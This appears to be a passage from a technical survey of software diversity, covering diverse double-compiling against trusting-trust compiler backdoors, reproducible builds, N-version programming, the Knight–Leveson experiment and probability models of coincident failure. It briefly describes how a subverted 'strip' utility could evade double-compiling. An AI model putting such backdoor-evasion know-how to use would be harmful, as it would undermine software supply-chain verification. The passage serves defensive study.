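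Wheeler's own tcc trial falls short of this standard because GCC compiled the first tcc in the chain and also served as T. A flaw in GCC aimed at tcc could have affected both sides equally, so the trial could reveal tampering at a later step but could not rule out such a flaw.

### Reproducible builds

A larger movement has since taken up the difficulty Wheeler had with Fedora. A *reproducible build* gives the same executable, bit for bit, whenever anyone repeats it from the same source and recorded conditions. Levsen, van der Waa and kpcyrd (2025), in *a tale of several distros joining forces for a common goal*, date the idea back more than 30 years. A contributor to the Unix history mailing list TUHS recalls that the company Cygnus tested GNU compilers this way in the 1990s, building programs on many types of machine until the results were identical.

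Reproducible builds protect against tampering between the source and the finished file. At the software company SolarWinds, intruders inserted a backdoor while the build system was compiling. Someone who rebuilds the program elsewhere will get a different file and notice the tampering.

The Reproducible Builds project aims for identical rebuilds of 100% of the Debian Linux distribution, according to its test page *gcc-defaults*. Compilers have been among the difficult cases. The project's *gcc-11* page lists a failed match for a GCC 11 package in April 2024, and its *gcc-15* page lists another for an experimental GCC 15 package in March 2025. Each result comes from one build for one type of ARM processor, so neither rules out a match under more tightly controlled build conditions.

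However, if everyone rebuilds with the same subverted compiler, they all get the same subverted file. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) acknowledges this weakness and points to double-compiling as the way to detect such a compiler.

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (July 2026) describes an attack that gets past both methods. It hides a flaw in `strip`, a utility that removes unneeded information from executables after compilation. Double-compiling normally changes the compiler but not such utilities, so the subverted `strip` processes the files on both sides of the comparison and no difference shows up. Wheeler's GCC trial trusted the surrounding tools, so it was open to the same kind of attack. In his dissertation, Wheeler had already proposed treating those tools as part of the compiler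 under test to prevent this. That requires their source code and a separate, trusted set of tools to rebuild them.

### Starting from a very small program

*Bootstrappable builds* reduce the number of executables people have to trust. Developers start with a program small enough to examine by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler. One such project, builder-hex0, supplies a small operating-system kernel for building compilers without trusting a ready-made executable. Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell*, from January 2026, starts from the standard Unix command language.

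These chains can be combined with double-compiling, which can check whatever executables are left at the bottom. Developers used it to check GNU Mes, a simple C compiler used for building the Guix operating system from source. They compiled Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got a bit-for-bit identical Mes each time. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of his method on a real executable by anyone else. He also points out that the three distributions share many components and that the first three compilers were all versions of GCC, so a flaw old enough to be in all of them could have gone unnoticed.

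Work on the Lisp compiler SBCL has come close to the same check. Christophe Rhodes, one of its developers, worked on making its build give identical results whichever Lisp system compiled it first. He was looking for bugs and found many, including lists that came out in a different order on different systems.

Most other work has consisted of demonstrations. In 2018 Yrjan Skrimstad at the University of Oslo planted a self-copying flaw in a compiler for the Go language and detected it by double-compiling with three starting compilers. In a 2023 master's thesis at KTH in Stockholm, Niklas Rosencrantz applied the method to a staged theft of cryptocurrency. Christensen's *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment*, another KTH thesis project, concerns the method's use in automated systems that rebuild and test software after every change.

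Double-compiling seems to be rarely, if ever, a routine step for production compilers. In November 2023 Martin Monperrus asked on the Reproducible Builds mailing list for a ready-to-use way to double-compile GCC as part of building packages. Andrius (2023) replied in *diverse double-compilation* and pointed him to live-bootstrap, a project that builds GCC starting from a tiny program.

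## N-version programming and the Knight–Leveson experiment

Two teams that each write a program from the same specification share no source code, so an exact comparison like the one in double-compiling won't work. Instead, one can compare what the programs do when they run. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed a method for this called *N-version programming*. They took the idea from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a component and use a majority vote to hide the failure of one. Three copies of a program would all fail on the same inputs, so Chen and Avižienis wanted separate teams to write different programs.

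The customer writes one specification and gives it to N teams, often two or three, that don't communicate with each other. Each team writes a complete program. The finished system runs all N versions side by side on the same inputs, and a separate program called the *voter* collects their outputs and passes on the majority's answer. For longer calculations, the specification also defines *cross-check points*, where every version submits an intermediate result to a vote before it continues.

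If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more of them fail together on about 3 inputs in a million. Such figures made the method look cheap. In 1984 Avižienis suggested that developers could save money and gain reliability by combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification and testing. Someone else proposed buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

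### Voting and comparison

A majority vote needs at least three versions and *masks* a failure. If one version of three returns a wrong answer, the other two outvote it and the system carries on. A comparison needs just two versions but can only *detect* a failure, which is enough if the system has a safe way to stop.

The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed, with two programs running on different microprocessors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself after a fixed delay. The crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for the signals and points around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed.

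Majority voting and comparison can give different results with the same three versions. Suppose the correct answer is 8, but two versions return 7 and the third returns 8. The voter outputs 7, and nobody notices the error. A comparison that raises an alarm at any disagreement would catch it.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes an Airbus flight-control design that can detect a fault and keep operating. One computer monitors another that runs different software, and the pair shuts down if their outputs differ too much. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over.

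### Correct versions that disagree

Versions can disagree even when none of them is faulty. Suppose a program must open a valve when a calculated temperature reaches 100 degrees. Version A adds its figures in one order and gets 99.9999, while version B uses another order and gets 100.0001. Both results are accurate enough, but A leaves the valve shut and B opens it. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson named this the *consistent comparison problem* in 1989.

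Adding a tolerance doesn't solve this problem, because two slightly different results can fall on either side of any cutoff. If programmers treat every value within 0.001 of 100 as equal to 100, then for a value close to 99.999, one version's result may fall just inside the tolerance and the other's just outside. Rounding has the same defect.

Three versions always produce a majority on a single yes-or-no decision. But two such decisions in a row create four possible routes through the program, and three correct versions can each take a different one. The voter may then find no majority even though no version contains a fault.

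Voting on each output separately can give a worse result than using a single version when the outputs depend on one another. Suppose three trains are waiting at a junction and any one of them may go first. Version A gives a green signal to the first train, B to the second and C to the third. All three choices are correct, but each signal gets two votes for red, so no train moves.

The usual remedy is to put a cross-check point before each important decision and make all versions continue with the same agreed value. The specification then has to prescribe which intermediate values every team calculates, and in what order, so the teams have less room to design different programs.

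Some applications avoid the problem. A railway signal is either on or off, so the program has no imprecise number to compare with a threshold. A reactor's protection system does calculate with imprecise numbers, but in a borderline case either shutting the reactor down or waiting is acceptable, and conditions soon move away from the borderline. For continuous control, as on the Airbus, engineers can let the outputs differ within a window. A wider window causes fewer false alarms but hides small failures.

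### The 1986 experiment

Early trials of N-version programming could not show whether separately developed programs fail independently. The experimenters in two of them assumed independence and counted an output as correct if both versions agreed on it, so they could not have noticed the same error in both versions. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports an experiment designed to test this assumption.

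The programmers were students in graduate and final-year computer science classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, a task that came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes, along with a set of parameters. It tests the points against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results according to rules in the input and determines whether to launch an interceptor.

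A group at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina had already used the task and found its specification ambiguous, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other but let them consult any books, as programmers at separate companies might. Students emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

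Each student got 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. A finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a single set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

They then ran all 27 programs on 1,000,000 random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Every program had to produce 241 yes-or-no values for each input: a 15-by-15 table, the 15 conditions and the launch decision. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its values differed from the reference program's. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.

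The programs were reliable. Of the 27, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of the inputs. Most programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated.

But on 1,255 inputs, two or more of the 27 programs failed. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and five or more on 119. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

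### How many coincident failures to expect by chance

Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same input, so Knight and Leveson had to work out how often this should happen. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' separate failure rates. If the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of 27 terms, one for each program, in which that program fails and all the others succeed. The remaining probability is the chance that two or more fail:

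P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

In n tests one therefore expects about n × P_more coincident failures. The actual number K will vary somewhat by luck, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation, √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more)). The statistic z gives the distance between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations:

z = (K − n × P_more) / √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more)).

With n = 1,000,000 and K = 1,255, Knight and Leveson got z = 100.51. If the failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 in only about one experiment in a hundred. Their published z implies an expected K of about 126 under independence, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the programs failed together roughly ten times as often as independence predicts.

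The excess is much larger for inputs on which three or more programs failed together. Multiplying the individual failure rates gives an expected total of about 0.45 such inputs in the million, but the experiment produced 704.

Some pairs of programs overlapped in their failures much more than these totals suggest. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323, so it never gave a correct answer when version 8 failed. Given their individual failure rates, two independent programs would be expected to fail together on only 0.3 inputs in a million. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson identified in their first analysis involved programs from both universities, so classmates copying each other's approach can't explain them.

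### Faults the programmers shared

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, all of them honest mistakes. About half involved two or more programs.

One shared fault arose because four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent if the computer keeps enough digits, but cosines hardly change for angles near zero. The cosine of 1 degree is about 0.99985 and that of half a degree about 0.99996, so both round to 1.000 even though one angle is twice the other. The specification required programs to compare numbers with limited precision, using a function that Knight and Leveson had supplied, so the four programs sometimes gave wrong answers in borderline cases. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it caused more than one program to fail on only eight inputs.

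The other example involves deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their programs differed, this mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times. The first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

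Knight and Leveson attribute the first fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry. Neither fault comes from an ambiguous specification. They class two other faults, both ordinary slips, as unrelated to faults in other programs. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path, which caused 607 failures, and another typed `y[i]` for `y[j]`, which caused 1,297. A slip like this is unlikely to make two programs fail together unless the affected parts do similar work.

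A fuller study, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson's *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), found two ways the programs failed together. Sometimes programmers made equivalent logical errors because some parts of the task were harder than others. In other cases, errors that looked quite different caused failures on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues attribute this to special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

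Suppose two of three radar points coincide. One program might go wrong when it calculates the angle formed by the three points, because one side of the angle has no length. Another might handle the angle correctly but go wrong when it fits a circle around the points. The two programs would contain different mistakes, but both would fail on this input.

So even programs that use different methods can fail together, and it is hard to predict coincident failures by listing faults and looking for matching pairs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already used a probability model in 1985 to show that failures can be dependent just because some inputs are harder than others.

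### The critics and the replies

Most of the criticism came from Avižienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) quotes their objections and answers them in a somewhat heated tone.

The critics complained that the programmers were students doing coursework. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, 21 had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA experiments used students too, and that paying those students for a summer's work is unlikely to have made their mistakes more varied. They also mention an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed together with one by a Virginia student who had none. This is a fair answer to these critics, but one experienced programmer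 can't show how 27 would have done. Knight and Leveson also suspect, without evidence, that professionals would make less varied mistakes than students.

Avižienis also argued that the experiment had tested a casual programming process rather than N-version programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as its inventors had published it at the time. They also pointed to a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs using a process close to the one the critics recommended. A group that included Kelly tested those programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. This seems to me the strongest of the replies because it rests on experimental evidence.

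UCLA's own evidence came from a flight-control experiment with six programs, each written in a different language. Before acceptance, the team removed 82 faults, including only one identical pair. Later testing revealed five more, again including one identical pair. Knight and Leveson object that the team counted faults and published no failure rates. As their own experiment showed, different faults can make programs fail together, so a small number of identical faults doesn't show that the programs fail independently. The figures also suggest that identical faults survive testing more often than others, although with so few faults this could be luck.

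Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agree that life-critical software needs more, but they used the tests only to make sure that the programs were good enough for the experiment. The students had already tested their own work. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the inputs for that experiment may have been deliberately difficult. So poor quality does not explain the result. Later evidence suggests, however, that much heavier testing can remove shared faults.

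Avižienis objected that the six-page specification gave the programmers too little scope for different solutions, compared with UCLA's 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that they had deliberately left out all advice on how to solve the problem. UCLA's document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, and the UCLA researchers themselves concluded that they had overspecified part of it. Knight and Leveson have the better case on this point, because additional instructions make programs more alike.

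A flawed specification could also have misled all the programmers in the same way. This happened in an experiment with reactor software at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, where, Bishop reports, specification faults made up 12 of the initial 104 faults and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson believe that none of the shared faults in their own experiment arose this way, and the two examples they describe support this.

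Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted a group of three programs as failed whenever at least two of them failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that the system produces a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when someone needs one. Their reply is right for an aircraft that has to keep flying, but Joseph's distinction matters for a comparison, which detects an error as long as the outputs differ.

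The distinction made little difference here. A later analysis took the vote separately on each of the 241 values and got the same results. If two programs had been wrong about different values, the other two programs in the group would have outvoted the wrong one on each value. The unchanged results therefore suggest that programs that failed together were usually wrong about the same value and, because each value is either yes or no, gave the same wrong answer.

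### Whether the task exaggerated the effect

The experiment covered only one task, and Bishop gives a reason to think that this task produces unusually many coincident failures. Many of the task's conditions are true if any one group of radar points passes a test. A program may therefore misjudge one group without anyone noticing, because another group makes the condition true, an effect Bishop calls *error masking*.

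Suppose two programs each make an internal error on 1 input in 100, independently, but other data hide any such error on nine inputs out of ten. Each program then visibly fails on 1 input in 1,000, so the product rule predicts that both fail on 1 in 1,000,000. But when the other data expose an error in one program, they also expose any error in the other, so the true figure is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The programs fail together ten times as often as the product rule predicts, even though they made no related mistakes. Bishop estimates that masking could multiply coincident failures in the missile task by ten or a hundred.

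This weakens the conclusion that programmers think alike, but it does not make the versions' failures independent, because a voter receives only the outputs. Masking also cannot account for everything, since Knight and Leveson found that some programmers had made the same mistake. The size of the effect will vary from task to task, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs.

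The programs in the NASA project calculated an aircraft's acceleration from a set of sensors, some of which might be broken. This task left little scope for error masking. Ten of the 20 programs contained no known faults, and 60% to 80% of the possible groups of three masked every failure, depending on the operating conditions. But Bishop reports that the average group of three still failed about a quarter as often as a single program. The main cause was nearly identical faults, which came from misunderstanding the specification or the problem.

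Two of the NASA faults caused many coincident failures even though they were different. Both were in the part of the program that decides which sensors to ignore. When a sensor broke or recovered, one program could use too many sensors and another too few, for unrelated reasons, so both calculated the wrong acceleration.

Failures can also coincide less often than independence predicts. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor-protection programs. In a follow-up, researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs never did, because one program's fault always turned the output to 1 and the other's always turned it to 0, so whenever one was wrong, the other was right. A later model by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller allows for such cases.

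The critics were right that the development process affects how many shared faults remain. One of them, Lyu, later ran a flight-control project at the University of Iowa with the company Rockwell. After the first round of acceptance tests, 7 of its 12 programs had no known faults. An average group of three failed about 13 times less often than a single program, or about 58 times less often when the voter also corrected intermediate results. After the second round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults, so development and testing had removed most of the faults before any voting took place.

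### Comparing versions during testing

Developers can also use several versions to find faults before putting any into service. In *back-to-back testing*, they run the versions on many inputs and investigate the disagreements, so they don't have to work out the correct output for every test by hand.

Bishop reports that the method found 31 of 33 faults in a repeat of the reactor project, 18 of 27 in a trial with the missile programs, and 123 of 270 in a trial with a different task, about as many as other methods found. One likely reason for the gap is that the reactor team examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed, whereas the other teams counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified the faulty program. If two programs share a fault, they outvote the correct one and the fault goes unrecorded. Unlike the others, the reactor team also repaired faults and tested again,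 which could expose faults that the earlier ones had hidden.

Neither procedure can detect a fault that makes all the versions give the same wrong answer. In the reactor project, all the final "perfect" programs turned out to share a fault because the acceptance test was wrong.

### Whether voting still pays

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that N-version programming can be worthwhile even if failures are not independent. A customer with a fixed budget could spend it either on three programs of ordinary quality and a voter, or on one very good program. Voting is the better choice if it reduces failures by more than the extra work on a single program would. Hatton thought that it did, and that the advantage would grow as customers demanded higher reliability.

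*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) examines Hatton's argument using the missile data. A single program failed about 698 times in a million on average, and a group of three, averaged over all possible groups, failed about 37 times, so voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the calculated factor would be about 640. The shortfall is large, but a factor of 19 is still considerable, and Hatton doubted that ordinary extra effort on one program could match it.

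However, the programs varied widely around that average. Eight of the 27 single programs failed less often than the average group of three, and six of those eight never failed in the tests. A customer who could reliably produce or recognise such a program would not need the other two. The experimenters could identify these programs using random inputs and a reference program, but a customer usually has neither a million realistic tests nor a program already known to be right.

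Bishop supposes that each program has probability p of being free of faults, and pessimistically assumes that any two faulty programs will outvote the third. The chance that a group of three has a fault-free majority is then p²(3 − 2p). If p is one half, this is also one half, so voting gains nothing. If p is 0.9, voting cuts the risk from 10% to about 3%. Voting gives the best protection to programs that are already good, though in practice it also helps when two programs have faults that cause failures on different inputs.

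Hatton's claim that better programs gain more from voting is harder to confirm. To imitate an improving development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the least reliable missile programs one at a time and recalculated the factor. The overall trend supports Hatton, but the factor first fell from 19 to 7 after they removed the worst four programs. It then generally rose, reaching 92 after 15 removals.

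The NASA data show the opposite pattern. In the four operating conditions where a single program failed on fewer than 1 input in 2,000, voting reduced failures by a factor of only two to five. In the two conditions where single programs failed more often, it reduced them by factors of 12 and 64. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to measure this, but a simulation had also shown that dependence grows as programs improve.

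Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and testing tend to catch one-off slips, while mistakes that reflect a common misconception survive. If so, testing each program would remove mainly the faults that a vote could have masked anyway. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues against Hatton that, although voting improves reliability, the improvement is too small for its cost compared with other forms of fault tolerance.

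The dispute also depends on how much reliability the customer needs. US aviation rules require catastrophic failures of critical systems to be extremely rare, which in practice means no more than about one in a billion flight hours. An improvement by a factor of 19 is valuable for a program that fails once in 1,000 uses, but nobody can assume the same improvement at one failure in a billion. Knight and Leveson wanted evidence of such reliability before anyone relied on N-version programming where lives were at stake. Since their experiment, at least two more groups of programmers have supplied programs for the same test, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to AI systems instead of students. Littlewood and colleagues argue that knowing what voting will gain in a particular system would require measuring how strongly its versions' failures depend on each other and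 predicting how that will change as the versions improve.

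## The probability models of shared failure

A majority vote among three versions fails when at least two of them fail, counting a vote without a majority as a failure. Suppose each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent. The chance that two particular versions fail and the third succeeds is p²(1 − p), and there are three ways to choose the two. All three fail with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

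3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001, voting cuts failures more than 300-fold. Voting is more reliable than a single version when p is below one half, but less reliable when p is above one half, because most versions are then usually wrong.

Real programs gain much less than this. Two probability models from the 1980s help to explain why.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, consider everyone who might write a program to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these people whose programs would fail on x, and so the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on x. Later writers call θ(x) the *difficulty* of the input.

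*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example in which only four programs could result from the specification, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If the second and third programs fail on a certain input and the other two don't, the difficulty of that input is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

The model represents perfectly separate development as a customer drawing two versions independently and at random. On a particular input x, each version fails with probability θ(x) whether or not the other does, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

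In use, however, the inputs vary. Let E[θ] be the average difficulty, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. A single version fails with chance E[θ], and two versions fail together with chance E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition

Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

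The first term on the right is what the product rule predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically all inputs are equally hard. So any variation in difficulty makes coincident failures more frequent than the product rule predicts.

Suppose θ is 0.001 on 99% of inputs and 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Then

- E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599
- E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025
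- (E[θ])² = 0.00599² ≈ 0.000036.

Two versions fail together about 70 times as often as the product rule predicts, because one version's failure makes it more likely that the input is hard. Before either version runs, the chance of a hard input is 1%. After one version fails, that chance rises to 0.005/0.00599, or about 83%, and the second version's chance of failing is about 42%.

Voting hardly helps here. On the hard inputs, each version has a one-half chance of failing, so the vote fails as often as a single version. Over all inputs, the probability of failure is 0.0050 for a vote among three versions and 0.0060 for one version, whereas the formula for independent failures gives 0.0001 for the vote. Adding more versions never brings the figure below 0.005. If each version's chance of failing on the hard inputs were 0.6, each additional pair of versions would make the vote more likely to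 fail.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they chose values they thought reasonable. In their main illustration, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and only one program in ten fails on the hardest inputs. A single version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. A vote among five versions reduces this rate roughly a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take 17 versions instead of the five that the formula predicts.

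A low failure rate does not make failures independent. Suppose testing removes every fault that causes failures on the easy inputs, but none that cause failures on the hard 1%. A single version then fails with probability 0.005, and two fail together with probability 0.0025. That is 100 times the rate independence would predict, up from 70 times before testing. Each program is more reliable, but adding a second one now reduces the failure rate by a smaller proportion. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to programs under repair and examines this trade-off between making versions more reliable and keeping them varied.

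The result also means that when two programs in an experiment fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, the only cause may be that some inputs are harder than others. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, acknowledge that their baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so they analyse unusual inputs separately.

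### Two development methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allows the two teams to use different methods, A and B. For example, a manager might require different programming languages or kinds of testing. *Forced diversity* means imposing such differences instead of just separating the teams and hoping that differences arise.

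A method makes some programs more likely and others less likely or impossible. Each method therefore has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). If the manager draws one version from each method, separately, both fail on input x with chance θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaged over all inputs, this is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the *covariance*, is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if inputs that are harder than average with one method tend to be harder than average with the other, and negative if they tend to be easier. If A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance of θ, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

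Take the same figures as before, but let the hard 1% be different inputs for A and for B. On 98% of inputs both difficulties are 0.001. On 2% one of them is 0.5 and the other 0.001. The chance that both versions fail is

0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011.

This is less than a third of the 0.000036 that independence predicts. Each version is exactly as reliable as before.

The advantage depends on how far the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

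| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0025 | 70 times as often |
| Half | 0.0013 | 35 times as often |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000036 | the same |
| None | 0.000011 | 0.3 times as often |

Forced diversity therefore does as well as independence only if the inputs that are hard with one method are, on the whole, no harder than average with the other. Two programs in different languages may look nothing alike and still fall short if the difficulty lies in the geometry rather than the language.

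Falling short can still be worthwhile. The square (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so its average isn't either, and multiplying it out gives

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. Littlewood and colleagues think that real methods always differ somewhat in what they make difficult, which would make Eckhardt and Lee's figure the most pessimistic case.

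But if B is a poor method, a mixed pair can be worse than two A versions. Suppose that on A's hard inputs, A's programs fail 50% of the time and B's fail 60% of the time, and that B's also fail 90% of the time on some inputs that A's handle well. Although the methods have different weaknesses, the chance that both programs in a mixed pair fail on A's hard inputs is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for two A versions.

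Whether variety helps also depends on how the system combines its versions. In some reactor protection systems, either of two programs can order a shutdown, so the system fails to shut down only if both fail. For systems in which one working version is enough, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, it is best to spread the versions as evenly as possible across all available methods. With five versions and three methods, A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC.

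They found no such simple rule for a vote among three, and forced diversity can make a vote less reliable. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of hard input. All programs written with method A fail on the first and second kinds, those written with B on the second and third, and those written with C on the first and third. Three A programs always fail together, so their vote fails on two thirds of the hard inputs. If the customer takes one program from each method, exactly two of the three fail on every hard input, so the vote fails on all of them. A comparison that stops at any disagreement would catch these failures, because the third program is right and disagrees with the other two.

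Littlewood and Miller also calculated the correlation between two groups' difficulties from real data. It was positive for the missile programs and negative in an experiment where researchers had deliberately inserted errors into programs, though Littlewood and colleagues consider the second case rather contrived. Both calculations needed a sample of programs from each group, which a customer who orders two programs will never have.

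Managers therefore have to choose methods largely by judgement. They may know what mistakes a language or testing technique tends to let through, but they seldom know how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. In *When does "diversity" in development reduce common failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) still list as an open question which practices work best.

### Failing together and passing a comparison

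The formulas above give the chance that both versions fail. Someone who compares two outputs wants to know how often the comparison will pass even though both are wrong, which is a different quantity. People often mistake either quantity for a third, the chance that both versions give the same wrong output.

Suppose two programs calculate how much fuel an aircraft needs. The correct answer is 500 kilograms, but one program returns 430 and the other 432. An exact comparison detects the error, but a comparison that allows a 5-kilogram difference for rounding misses it. A comparison that checks only some of the outputs can also miss an error.

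The chance that a comparison passes when both versions are wrong is therefore at least the chance of identical wrong outputs and at most the chance that both fail. If the output is a single yes or no, these three chances are equal, because only one wrong output is possible. In the first worked example, an exact comparison of such outputs would pass with both versions wrong on 0.25% of inputs. Agreement between the two versions would reduce the chance of a wrong answer only from 0.6% to 0.25%, compared with about 0.004% if the versions failed independently.

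With more possible outputs, the comparison misses more errors if failing versions tend to give the same wrong one, even if the inputs are no harder. Suppose there are three possible wrong outputs and failing versions choose evenly among them. Two failing versions then match a third of the time, and the comparison misses errors on about 0.08% of inputs. If instead 80% of failing versions give the same wrong output and 10% give each of the others, two failing versions match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, and the comparison misses errors on about 0.17% of inputs.

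*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this. It counts how often two language models give the same wrong answer and compares this with a baseline that reflects how often other models agree when they get that question wrong.

The terms for shared failure don't consistently separate identical wrong outputs from different ones. Knight and Leveson define "common mode failures" as identical wrong outputs on the same input, but their statistical test counted every input on which two programs failed. Eckhardt and Lee use "coincident errors" for both identical and different wrong outputs, because they assumed that nobody could take over a critical system if the versions disagreed.

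### Random versions and a fixed mix of inputs

Both models assume that the customer draws versions independently at random. Real customers don't choose programmers this way, but the assumption is a reasonable way to describe not knowing in advance what a team will produce. It fails if the draws are linked, for instance because both teams consult the same mistaken adviser. Both versions may then fail together on a particular input x with probability greater than θ(x)². A mistake in the specification still fits the models, because nearly everyone who follows the specification fails on the affected inputs, so θ is close to 1 there.

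The results are also averages over all the pairs that the customer might have drawn. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input, even if they come from a population for which all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads in two tosses, which does not show that the coin is biased.

Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance formula also holds for two finished programs if each difficulty is replaced by 1 when the program fails on that input and 0 when it doesn't. Finding those values would require testing every input, so a more practical approach is to sort the inputs into classes, estimate each program's failure rate in each class, multiply the two rates within each class, and average the products. If two programs each fail on half of a hard class that makes up 1% of inputs, and on 0.1% of the rest, this method gives a joint failure rate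 of 0.0025, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates gives 0.000036. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat the result as the lowest joint failure rate a supplier may claim, because difficulty probably varies within each class too.

The other main assumption is that inputs arrive independently, in a fixed mix. If the system moves to a place where 10% of inputs are hard instead of 1%, the same two versions from the first example fail together on 2.5% of inputs, ten times as often as before. In continuous control, each reading resembles the last, so failures may come in bursts. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a whole flight as one input in such cases.

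### When somebody plants the flaw

A planted flaw undermines the assumption of a fixed mix of inputs, because the attacker picks the input. E[θ] gives almost no weight to a secret trigger. Accidental faults also become more dangerous if an attacker knows which inputs are hard. In the first worked example, choosing a hard input raises the chance that both versions fail from 0.25% to 25%.

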